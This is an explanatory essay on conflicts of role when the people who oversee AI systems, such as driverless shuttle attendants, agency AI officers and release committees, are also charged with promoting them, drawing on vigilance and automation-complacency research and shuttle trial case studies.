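# Conflicts of Role When the Overseers of an AI System Also Promote It

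## Who oversees an AI system, and who promotes it

In December 2025 the transport company Circuit advertised in Boca Raton, Florida, for a *Safety Operator and Technology Ambassador*, who would watch a driverless shuttle for danger and also explain the technology to its riders. Many other roles around AI systems also require one person or body to look for reasons to stop a system while working for its success. Officials who vet a government agency's AI tools may also have to get staff to use them, and executives who decide whether a new model is safe enough to release also answer for the company's revenue.

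AI policy relies heavily on human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system. People monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. They write that many fields now regard oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real means of doing so. A conflicting second role, such as promoting the system, is one possible cause of such failures. It is hard to spot because the organisation chart still shows an overseer.

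### Two duties in one post

An overseer is a person or body whose job is to watch an AI system for danger, judge its safety or stop it. A promotional role is any duty to win acceptance, users, revenue or progress for the system. This includes selling it, as well as less direct work such as hosting passengers or helping to train the next version. For instance, Tesla's *AI Safety Operator* job advertisement describes a driver on the company's supervised self-driving team who also collects audio and camera data for testing and training.

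A conflict of role exists when doing one of a person's duties well makes another harder to do, even if the person gains nothing. A conflict of interest exists when a person's own gain could sway a judgement that others trust them to make. People often confuse the two, but an example from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference. An HR manager uses an AI system to help choose whom to interview, and must also catch unfairness in the system's choices. Suppose the only way to fix an unfair shortlist is to invite extra candidates who look weaker on paper. The manager should invite them as overseer, but has the task of inviting only the best candidates as recruiter. These duties conflict even though nobody has offered the manager money. If the employer then added a bonus for filling posts quickly, the manager would also have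 a conflict of interest, but cancelling the bonus would not remove the conflict of role.

Medicine has studied conflicts of interest for longer. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* treats a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk, whether or not anyone gives way to it. It distinguishes this from a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties call for different actions and neither clearly comes first, and from a conflict of commitment, which concerns time and effort. A conflict of role can take either form. For AI overseers, though, the ranking of the duties is often clear on paper. Hardly anyone would argue that answering a rider's question should come before braking for a pedestrian, but an overseer may not keep to that ranking when busy.

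Research on stress at work has terms for the problems of holding more than one role. *An overview of role stress theory and recent research advances*, a review of work on newly qualified nurses, uses Kahn and colleagues' term inter-role conflict for clashing expectations from a person's different roles. *The Moderating Effect of Organizational Identification* adds role overload, which occurs when someone holds several roles without the time or energy to perform them. Both works mainly examine how the strain affects the worker, such as by lowering job satisfaction, whereas in oversight the concern is for the people who depend on the worker.

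The last term is stop authority, the recognised power to halt a system, a test or a release without first getting permission. The clearest models come from outside AI. At Hanford, a nuclear site in Washington State, the Department of Energy's *Stop Work Policy for Hanford Site Contractors* (2013) gives every employee, regardless of employer, the authority to stop work immediately and "without fear of reprisal" if they believe conditions are dangerous. They do not have to prove the danger first. The responsible supervisor then resolves the issue, so the employee who stopped the work does not make the final decision on restarting it. At SLAC, a US national laboratory, stop-work actions take precedence over all other priorities and procedures.

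Such policies go beyond the law. US workers may refuse to do dangerous work themselves, but according to the magazine Safety+Health, they do not have the same protection when they stop other people's work. Someone who halts an AI system is usually stopping other people's work.

The EU's AI Act partly addresses who oversees an AI system. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* text calls for a design that lets overseers disregard or override an output and stop the system safely, through a "stop" button or something similar. The article takes effect in December 2027 for some of these systems and in August 2028 for others. *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support.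 It also leaves those organisations free to arrange their own resources. Neither article bars an employer from giving the overseer a promotional role.

### Three kinds of overseer

Writers on oversight usually classify it by how closely a human is involved in each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard version, in which a human in the loop approves every decision, a human on the loop monitors and handles exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. For conflicts of role, it is more useful to ask what the overseer can stop and what else the employer wants from them.

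**The person beside the running system** can stop one machine or one output, often with only seconds to act. This group includes safety operators, who supervise automated vehicles on board or remotely, and radiologists who check an AI tool's reading of a scan. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, the engineer Phil Koopman distinguishes supervisors, who must notice trouble and step in even if the vehicle never requests help, from staff who only answer the vehicle's requests, for example about the colour of a traffic light. Staff who wait for requests can do a little of a second job in between, if they stay alert enough to respond, but supervisors have no such breaks. The second role at this level is usually service. A National Academies report on the transit workforce describes the on-board worker of an automated vehicle as an "operator/attendant", who monitors safety, helps with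 fares and answers passengers' questions.

The manager who approves a system's use works from reports and totals, over weeks or months, and can keep a tool out of a whole organisation or withdraw it. In a hospital, this might be the clinical lead who suspends an AI tool for certain diagnoses. In US federal agencies, much of the work falls to the chief AI officer, whom the government has also made responsible for promoting adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) redefines these officers as "change agents and AI advocates" and, in the same list, gives them the task of mitigating risks from higher-impact AI. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes them as responsible for both compliance and championing the agency's AI strategy.

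**The executive or committee that decides on release** acts before the public has the system. This overseer matters most at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The leaders who approve or reject the safeguards also run the business. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers decisions about both development and deployment, and the company presents it partly as a way to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs. Whoever applies such a policy has to weigh the case for the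 product as well as the case against it.

### How a second role can do harm

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only with the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the job. They list role conflicts only as a threat to intentions, which seems too narrow. A second role could also take up the attention an overseer needs to understand the situation, or leave them with too much to lose by using a real power to intervene. Role conflicts could therefore undermine oversight in three ways, and each would leave different evidence.

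The simplest route is through attention. The second job takes the overseer's eyes or mind off the system, so they miss the danger. Good evidence would be a record of where the person was looking, or a comparison of how quickly the same people notice the same faults with and without the other task. The comparison is essential because people are poor at long passive watching even with nothing else to do, so an attendant who misses a hazard while chatting to a passenger might have missed it in silence too.

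On the judgement route, the overseer sees the warning sign but makes too little of it, putting it down to a glitch or deciding that it falls within the acceptable range. This need not involve dishonesty. The National Academies committee notes that a secondary interest can influence people without their being conscious of it, and that even small gifts may do so. Decisions about frontier models leave plenty of room for such influence. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold is partly a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence.

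Proof is harder to find here than on the attention route. The committee considers it usually impossible to establish motives in a particular case, because many decisions are close calls with respectable reasons on either side. The best evidence therefore comes from comparing groups. Researchers can show the same material to people with and without a stake in the answer, preferably assigning the stake at random, and see whether their verdicts differ. Testimony is weaker evidence. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen industry professionals. Six raised a conflict between fairness and profitability, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off compliance. People in the industry evidently recognise the problem, but fifteen interviewees from the researchers' own networks cannot show how common it is.

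Attention and judgement are easy to confuse from outside, because both end in a danger that nobody reported. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating them with signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from normal output, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the evidence they have. Let H be the share of dangerous events that an overseer flags, and F the share of harmless events that they flag by mistake. Then

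d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A higher c means that the overseer wants more evidence before speaking up. Three invented overseers show how this works.

| Overseer | Dangers flagged (H) | Harmless events flagged (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches everything, neutral threshold | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
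| Same threshold, looks away for a quarter of events | 67.5% | 7.5% | 1.89 | 0.49 |
| Watches everything, wants stronger evidence | 67.5% | 1.75% | 2.56 | 0.83 |

The distracted overseer and the reluctant one miss exactly the same share of dangers, so a count of misses cannot tell them apart. False alarms help, because the reluctant overseer raises far fewer. But the distracted overseer's c has risen too, although this person never changed their standard, so an analyst who looked only at c would diagnose bias when the overseer was in fact looking away. Eye-tracking or something like it, used alongside the scores, would help avoid this mistake. Overall accuracy is not a substitute, because it can stay the same when people's standards change. The experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found similar accuracy across different designs of AI assistance, but designs that recommended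 an answer lowered the amount of evidence people required, even if they had expertise in the subject.

When the problem is the authority to stop the system, the overseer sees the danger and judges it correctly, but the system keeps running. The rules may require a signature from someone with a launch date to meet, or the overseer may have full authority on paper but have to explain a cancelled service to the manager who sets their pay. Sterz and colleagues mention a milder version, in which people who know they must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. Signal detection scores would not reveal any of these problems, because the overseer may have flagged everything they should.

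To show that promotion has influenced oversight, an investigator would look for a dated warning followed by continued operation, along with records of who decided to continue and what happened to people who had stopped things before. An overruled warning is not proof by itself, since the managers may have had good reasons. The case is stronger if similar warnings led to a halt when they reached someone with no promotional duties. A record with no halts offers almost no reassurance, because the overseer may have found no reason to stop the system or may have been afraid to stop it.

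### Why organisations combine the roles

The most obvious reason is cost. If the rules require a person on board, the operator already pays that person's wage, and having them greet passengers adds little expense. A separate host would add a second wage for every vehicle.

Expertise is another reason to let the same people oversee an AI system and promote it. The people who best understand how a system fails are often the ones who built it or use it every day. Gaube and colleagues treat user and overseer as roles that one person can hold at once. Their example is a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool, overrides its mistakes and reports the pattern to others who can fix it. An outsider with no stake in the tool might not recognize a bad reading. Combining the roles may also build users' trust, since nervous passengers may accept a driverless vehicle more easily if someone on board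 can explain why it just braked.

At the companies that build AI, the strongest reason for combining oversight and promotion is probably that it gives reviewers early access to the design. A reviewer who first sees a model the week before launch can do little except approve it or start a dispute, whereas one who works with the developers can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the person hired would work across the research, policy and product teams and help determine when a model needed further safeguards. The pay included equity, which gives the holder a personal stake in the company's value and so adds a conflict of interest to any conflict of role.

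Splitting oversight between people carries its own risk. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers and found that responsibility could diffuse between them.

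## Experiments on watching an automated system while doing another task

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people keep watch when they have no other task. How much a second task worsens an overseer's monitoring depends partly on this baseline.

### Watching with no other task

During the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, searching their radar screens for German submarines. Though well trained and motivated, they missed more and more signals as a flight went on. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, and Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory with a simulated radar display, the Clock Test. A pointer moved in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once, and the watcher only had to press a button after each double jump. Gizmodo's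 *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* reports about twelve double jumps per half-hour, in watches that usually lasted two hours.

Detection fell by about 10 percent within 30 minutes, then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement. Across later studies, at least half of the final loss came within the first 15 minutes.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that urging people to be especially attentive made no difference. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also helped a great deal. A passenger's question might therefore help a bored shuttle attendant, but the attendant has to answer it while the shuttle is moving.

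It is also unclear whether an overseer should have as little as possible to do. The National Academies chapter describes an experiment in which Jerison gave people three displays to watch, and their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed signals throughout. Loeb and colleagues found that a little extra mental demand helped, but the decline returned when the demand was greater.

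### Failing to see and declining to act

Researchers still disagree about why detections fall. In signal detection theory, watchers might lose sensitivity (d′), or they might adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they want more evidence before acting. By 1977 the psychologist John Swets had concluded that the criterion almost always became stricter, and that this often accounted for the whole decline. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of them. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern tasks are so easy that people hardly ever raise a false alarm. A stricter criterion should reduce both detections and false alarms, but when false alarms are already rare, only detections can fall much, and the result looks like lost sensitivity.

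*The vigilance decrement* adds a third possibility, that people stop attending for a while. They look away, daydream or nod off, and report nothing during that time. When Román-Caballero and colleagues reanalysed a large data set in 2022 with a method that allowed for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses in place of the apparent loss of sensitivity. This possibility is probably the most relevant of the three for an overseer with a second job, since someone who turns round to help a passenger has stopped watching, even if they are as good at recognising hazards and as willing to brake as before.

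An invented example shows how much damage a change in either measure could do. Suppose that each moment gives the overseer some amount of evidence that the system is in danger. In normal moments the evidence follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In dangerous moments it has the same spread but a mean of d′. The overseer stops the system whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion k. Then

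share of dangers caught = Φ(d′ − k)  and  share of normal moments stopped = Φ(−k),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The criterion with the lowest expected cost is

k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln(odds that the moment is normal × cost of a needless stop ÷ cost of a missed danger).

Suppose d′ is 2, dangerous and normal moments are equally likely, and both errors are equally bad. The logarithm is then zero, so the best criterion is 1.0. With this criterion, the overseer catches 84% of dangers and stops needlessly in 16% of normal moments.

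Suppose this overseer also promotes the system. Each needless stop annoys riders and has to be explained to a manager, so it becomes about 2.7 times as bad for the overseer, while a missed danger is as bad as before. The logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the best criterion moves to 1.5. The overseer now catches 69% of dangers and makes needless stops in 7% of normal moments. Missed dangers have almost doubled, from 16% to 31%, although the overseer sees as well as before and is responding sensibly to the consequences. A personal stake in the system's success could have the same effect.

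Suppose instead that the second job distracts the overseer, cutting d′ to 1 while the criterion stays at 1.0. The overseer then catches 50% of dangers, and needless stops remain at 16%. Greater caution could bring the catch rate back to 84%, but the overseer would then stop the system in half of all normal moments.

Danger is much rarer than even odds. If it were present in one moment out of a hundred, and both errors were still equally bad, the best criterion for an undistracted overseer would be 3.3, and they would catch about 10% of dangers. To return to a criterion of 1.0, they would have to treat a missed danger as 99 times as bad as a needless stop. So when danger is rare, an overseer is useful only if they care much more about missing it than about stopping needlessly, and a promotional role works against that priority.

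Experience may also raise the criterion, even if an employer does nothing to raise it. *The vigilance decrement* discusses Craig's analysis of 30 published studies, which suggests that people start a watch expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are.

### Automation complacency

Mackworth's watchers had to find every signal themselves, but someone who supervises an automated system mostly watches it get things right. This creates a further problem, automation complacency, in which people check the system less carefully because it usually works.

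The best-known demonstration is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for faults, and they were supposed to catch any faults it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

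*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the first of these experiments. It had 24 participants. Four gauges produced 16 faults in every ten-minute block, at unpredictable times. At high reliability, an automated routine caught 14 (87.5%) and left two for the person. At low reliability, it caught nine (56.25%) and left seven. When the routine missed a fault, no alarm sounded and a green "OK" light stayed on. The person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press the right key. The researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, but warned them that the routine was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

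Both groups had detected faults well when they practised without automation. Once the routine took over, the group whose routine varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection in the constant-reliability group stayed low. The gap was statistically significant in every block after the first. The researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but still detected fewer faults than the other group.

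The two groups did equally well at steering and fuel management, so the more watchful group had not neglected its other work. Both groups were equally busy, so being busy cannot fully explain complacency. Complacency came from combining other work with a system that always behaved the same way. This result is uncomfortable for operators of AI systems because their customers want consistent behaviour. The researchers suspected that complacency could still be a problem in systems with reliability of 99% or more, although they had not tested any.

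The experiments have some weaknesses as evidence about conflicts of role. Their instructions gave the other tasks priority, whereas a safety operator's instructions normally give monitoring priority. The finding that people monitored well with no other task also seems to come from comparing the two experiments, which is weaker evidence than testing the same people with and without other tasks.

The 1992 report contains a small test of that second kind. Another 24 people did the steering, fuel and gauge tasks by hand, and then software took over one task for ten minutes. When it took over steering or fuel, people responded to gauge faults faster than before. They also detected more of the faults, though this gain fell just short of statistical significance. The benefit shrank with practice. The evidence is weak, with only six people in each group, but it suggests that other work interferes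 with monitoring and that people can learn to manage some of the interference.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. Changing how tasks are assigned may help more. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people monitored automation better when tasks moved between person and machine during a session than when they stayed with one or the other.

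In the 1992 report, whether an automated routine of constant reliability caught 56% or 87.5% of faults made no difference to people's monitoring. This part of the original result has held up less well than others, as later experiments on whether people check less as a system becomes more reliable have had mixed results.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* estimates how far an automated system's reliability must drop, within a given period of monitoring, before there is a 50% chance that the person supervising it reports a failure. It reanalyses a 2026 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of automation that became less reliable. The same measure would suit research on conflicts of role. If people needed to see a larger drop when they also had customers to look after, the difference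 would measure how much the second job impaired their monitoring.

### Drivers who supervise automation

Studies in vehicles are more realistic, but small. *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues, 2020) analysed 13 drivers on a closed test track in Germany. At 60 km/h a lane-keeping system took over the steering, and the drivers either did nothing else, read tongue twisters aloud from a phone or typed them into it. Twenty seconds after they let go of the wheel, a signal prompted them to take over. On average they had their hands back on the wheel in 0.74 seconds with no other task, 1.03 seconds when reading and 1.21 seconds when typing. At that speed, a car travels almost eight metres in the extra time that typing added.

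Eleven of the 13 participants said they trusted the system when they had no other task, but only three said so about typing. Yet they looked up at the road least often while typing. They seem to have looked away because the task required it, despite their doubts about the car. An employer who gives a safety operator a screen-based job can't count on the operator's wariness to limit the distraction.

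The slower responses in this study came after an alarm. Spotting danger without one is harder, and this difference matters a good deal when the second task is conversation. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) reviews earlier research on takeovers, including an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers had to take control after an audible warning. A verbal task had no effect on how quickly they did so and only a minor effect on how well. By contrast, *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) gives failing to see hazards while talking to a passenger as an example of inattention blindness, in which people miss something visible because their attention is elsewhere.

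These findings are compatible. Conversation leaves the eyes and hands free, so a driver can still react quickly to a loud signal, but it may take up the attention needed to notice a cyclist whom the vehicle has not detected. This gives some experimental support to Koopman's distinction between supervisors and staff who only answer a vehicle's requests. Talking to passengers looks much safer for staff who wait for requests than for supervisors.

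Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that looking at something does not guarantee noticing it. Many accidents at junctions happen when a driver looks towards an approaching motorcycle and pulls out anyway. Eye-tracking can show that an overseer looked away from the road, but evidence that they were looking at the road is only weak evidence that they were paying attention.

Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, tried to measure the attention of seven people who took turns as the safety driver over 25 laps on the streets of Sydney. A camera tracked whether their heads, though not their eyes, pointed towards nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Attention gradually fell as they grew used to the vehicle, even though the study gave them no second task. The researchers rated attention as low in 10 of the 25 cases,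 but their method sorted the cases into two groups by similarity, so it would have produced a "low" group even if everyone had watched carefully.

An overseer with no assigned second job may still be inattentive. Research that Pandey reviews found that people supervising automated driving, in simulators and on real roads, tend to take up other activities because the work is monotonous. Uber's test operator in Tempe, Arizona, for example, was looking at a phone before a fatal crash in 2018. Greeting passengers may be better than scrolling on a phone, as an employer could argue, but a good comparison would also include an overseer who has regular breaks and nothing else to do while on watch.

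Better equipment might reduce the conflict. In Pandey's own experiment, people played the game Fruit Ninja in a simulator while an automated car drove. Those who received vibrations conveying what was happening on the road answered more questions about it correctly than the others, looked up less often and played about equally well. A shuttle attendant might benefit from something similar. But the vibrations can only convey what a sensor has detected, and an overseer is on board partly to notice hazards that the sensors miss.

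### What laboratory tasks leave out

Missing a drifting gauge in an experiment harms nobody, so professional safety operators, who face real stakes, might watch more carefully than volunteers in a simulator. But the wartime radar observers' detection declined even though they had a great deal at stake.

Faults are also far more common in the laboratory than in real operations. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants had at least two faults to catch every ten minutes, while a shuttle attendant may go for weeks without a real emergency. Since people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, the experiments may well overstate how well people oversee automated systems. The National Academies chapter suggests that operators might benefit from drills with many staged faults, because people who trained with frequent signals did better later, even after the signals became rare.

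The experiments also don't cover long shifts. A two-hour watch is long enough to show the usual decline, but not what happens in the seventh hour of a working day or the sixth month of a job in which nothing has gone wrong. Fatigue and habit could both make the decline worse.

The second tasks in these studies also differ from most promotional work. A participant can neglect a joystick or a phone game for a few seconds without offending anyone, but an attendant who breaks off from answering a passenger's question to watch the road may seem rude or make the passenger nervous. Unlike the participants, shuttle ambassadors also have an interest in making the automation look good, which gives them a reason to hesitate before braking hard in front of the people they are supposed to reassure.

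## Shuttle and bus staff who watch the vehicle and look after passengers

Staff on a shuttle or bus have to watch for hazards such as cyclists while passengers sit close enough to talk to them. Evidence about how well one person can attend to both the road and the passengers comes mostly from real services. These are more realistic than a simulator, but they rarely allow a comparison between staff who host passengers and staff who only watch.

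### The Boca Raton job, duty by duty

The Boca Raton job is part-time work on MiCa, an autonomous shuttle that the city provides with the companies Circuit and Guident. Circuit says the operator is on board "to satisfy regulatory and safety requirements" and is primarily responsible for monitoring the vehicle, its surroundings and the passengers' safety. The table lists the main duties, and its last column is inferred from the nature of each task.

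| Duty | When it arises | What it takes from the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor vehicle systems, pedestrians, traffic and passengers "at all times" | Throughout the ride | Nothing, since this is the watch |
| Respond to alerts and prompts on the onboard computers | Throughout the ride | Eyes, when the screen draws them from the road |
| Take over with a handheld controller | Rarely | Nothing, but it needs free hands |
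| Explain the technology and the service to riders | Whenever riders are curious | Attention, and often eyes |
| Clean windows and deal with spills | As needed, and promptly for spills | Eyes and hands |
| Log operations on a phone | During the shift | Eyes and hands |
| Inspect, start up, charge and park the shuttle | Before, between and after rides | Nothing |

Duties conflict when they arise while the shuttle is moving, because an operator cannot wipe the floor and watch a crossing at the same time. A sensible operator would leave a spill until the next stop, and Circuit may well teach this in training, though this isn't in the advertisement. Questions from riders are harder to put off, because answering them is part of the job.

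The pay is $19 an hour plus tips. Tips add a small conflict of interest to the conflict of role. Riders can reward a friendly explanation, but they will hardly notice the operator watching for hazards, and a sudden stop is unlikely to increase the tip. For an operator who expects a crash, the reasons to brake far outweigh a few dollars. If tips have any influence, it would be in doubtful cases, such as when the operator is unsure whether a pedestrian is about to step out.

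Circuit's instruction about intervening may matter more than the tips. Operators are to use the controller "only when absolutely necessary", which pushes them towards a higher threshold for intervening. There may be a good reason for this, since a person steering a shuttle with something like a video game controller could easily do worse than the software. But the instruction comes from the same employer that wants riders to leave with a good impression, and an operator can't easily tell which concern led to it.

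Circuit recruits people to both supervise the vehicle and look after passengers. It strongly prefers applicants with experience of video games, simulators or drones, and also those with a background in hospitality, tourism, events or customer service. After an initial screening, successful applicants attend a paid tryout that includes a driving simulation and exercises in taking over with the controller and dealing with the public. A tryout would reveal most about the conflict between the two roles if candidates had to perform both at once, for example by answering a rider's question just as a hazard appeared in the simulator. Those hired work four-hour shifts, twice the usual length of a watch on Mackworth's clock, a vigilance test.

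### The Las Vegas collision

The most detailed account of what an attendant did when something went wrong concerns a collision in Las Vegas on 8 November 2017, when a truck hit a driverless shuttle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, interviewed the attendant and reviewed video from inside and outside the shuttle. Its report, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), describes the event almost second by second.

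The shuttle was a Navya Arma, a small electric vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. The transport company Keolis ran it on a 0.6-mile downtown loop, with sponsorship from the motoring organisation AAA. Keolis had tested it for three weeks, and this was its first day carrying the public. The attendant had driven large coaches for about three years and had trained on the shuttle with the manufacturer's engineers.

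Shortly after noon, with seven passengers and the attendant on board, the shuttle turned into a street where a delivery truck was reversing towards an alley. According to Navya's incident report, the sensors detected the truck at 45 metres and the shuttle began to slow at 30 metres. It was programmed to stop three metres from any obstacle. The attendant had noticed the truck and felt the shuttle slow. When the shuttle was 3.1 metres from the truck and moving at about half a mile an hour, he pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution.

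As the truck kept coming, the attendant and the passengers waved at the driver, and the attendant hit the window with his palm. The driver had seen the shuttle earlier and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away, and he was now watching a pedestrian on his other side. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre struck it. The damage was minor and nobody was hurt.

The shuttle had a horn, but the attendant could sound it only with a handheld controller, which was in an enclosed storage space at one end of the cabin. The same controller would have let him drive the shuttle manually. He told investigators that he had considered doing so but had very little time. He also said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which matched Keolis's account of its policy. Yet when Keolis applied to import the shuttle, it assured the federal road safety regulator that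 trained staff would be positioned where they could take control if needed.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver backing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away. The one contributing factor it named was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. Keolis then required attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

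The investigators did not find that hosting passengers distracted the attendant. Navya's training booklet listed both receiving passengers and checking that the vehicle worked properly among his duties. But he saw the truck in good time, recognized the danger and pressed the button before the shuttle had fully stopped. If anything, the passengers helped him by waving too.

Attendants on this service nevertheless had many passengers to look after. AAA reported that the shuttle carried 32,827 riders in 1,515 hours over the year-long programme, or about 22 an hour, roughly one every three minutes. An attendant who greeted each rider and answered a question or two would have spent a good part of the day in conversation. One collision in which the attendant was paying attention is weak evidence of how attentive attendants were during the rest of the year.

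The case is much stronger evidence about the power to intervene. The attendant had the authority to stop the shuttle and used it, but the shuttle was already stopping, and being stationary did not protect it from a truck backing into it. He needed to make a noise or move the shuttle out of the way, and the driver of an ordinary bus would have had a horn and a reverse gear within reach.

### Fieldwork with shuttle attendants

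In *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, Fox and Martelaro (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University report on the work of attendants at a company that runs autonomous shuttles in several US cities. The team rode the shuttles, visited the remote monitoring centre, and interviewed attendants and support staff. It also observed tests of a collision warning system for ordinary buses in Canada.

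The attendants' working conditions were poor even apart from the demands of looking after passengers. Their seats lacked back support, and the cabin layout forced them to keep turning to see what was around the vehicle. The display was at an awkward height, so they often had to raise their arms to use it, which tired them and made them less accurate. At one site with complicated traffic, they had to intervene often and described the work as mentally and physically tiring.

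Remote staff watched several shuttles at once, often with more than ten windows open, and critical alerts appeared only as a visual cue inside one tab. The shuttles' emergency call button connected to an overseas support centre rather than the local monitoring team. Similarly, the Las Vegas attendant's intercom in 2017 would have reached Navya's control centre in Lyon.

Fox and Martelaro did not measure how many hazards the attendants missed, or test whether they noticed fewer while talking to riders. The project's video and eye-tracking recordings might show where attendants looked during conversations, but the final report includes no such analysis. The report attributes the heavy mental workload to traffic and manual interventions. The fieldwork is therefore good evidence that attendants have little attention to spare, but it does not show how much of their attention passengers take up.

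One recommendation is to reposition displays so that attendants can monitor both the passengers and the road without constantly turning their heads or bodies. This would make the work more comfortable, but it assumes that one person will keep doing both.

### CAVForth and its two-person crew

Two British bus trials put a second member of staff on board. CAVForth ran autonomous single-decker buses on a 14-mile route from the edge of Edinburgh across the Forth Road Bridge, at up to 80 km/h. ITPro's *Meet the CAVForth project* describes a crew of two, twice the staff of most buses: a safety driver, who always sat at the wheel, as UK law required, and a "captain", who took tickets, helped people board and answered their questions.

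Both were professional drivers, and they swapped places to avoid the monotony of supervising a bus that drove itself. Research on vigilance gives some support for this practice. Swapping also meant that each driver regularly acted as host, though not while at the wheel.

The captain's presence should have left the driver free to concentrate. But when ITPro's reporter took a ride, the journey soon became so uneventful that people on board, including the reporter, urged the driver to take his hands off the wheel to liven up a dull video. He eventually gave in, raised his hands and smiled for the cameras, and the bus carried on as before.

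This is one anecdote from one ride, and the people who distracted the driver were making a video, which few commuters do. The driver normally only rested his hands on the wheel, and he could still have taken control by tapping the brake. He also seems to have resisted at first. But for a moment, during a safety-critical job, he was performing for people who wanted him to show how little he was needed.

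The project's organisers had reason to welcome such a picture because they wanted public acceptance. They had chosen a smiley face as the logo because research suggested it would make the vehicle more approachable. Surveys by Edinburgh Napier University had found that people's opinions of autonomous buses improved greatly with exposure. Even if nobody told the driver to cooperate with a video, he might have felt that refusing would be unhelpful. Having a colleague host removed the driver's formal duty to entertain riders, but they could still reach him and he still represented the project.

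### MultiCAV and the operators' own accounts

*Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) is based on two interviews with each of the six safety operators in the MultiCAV trial in Oxfordshire. They were bus drivers who supervised an autonomous electric minibus in 2023. The first service ran for five weeks around a business park with a 20 mph limit. The second ran for seven weeks on a 10 km round trip to Didcot Parkway railway station, partly on a 40 mph road, and carried many more people. The drivers usually worked in pairs and took turns, with one supervising the bus while the other helped and talked to passengers.

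The employer, First Bus, chose the six from its own experienced drivers, based on their driving experience, their collisions over five years and the number of complaints from the public. It also treated a positive attitude towards the trial as a key attribute. This is understandable in a project that needs cooperative staff, but it means that the people responsible for catching the system's mistakes already viewed it favourably. Their enthusiasm shows in the interviews, where one of them described telling children on board that the bus was their future.

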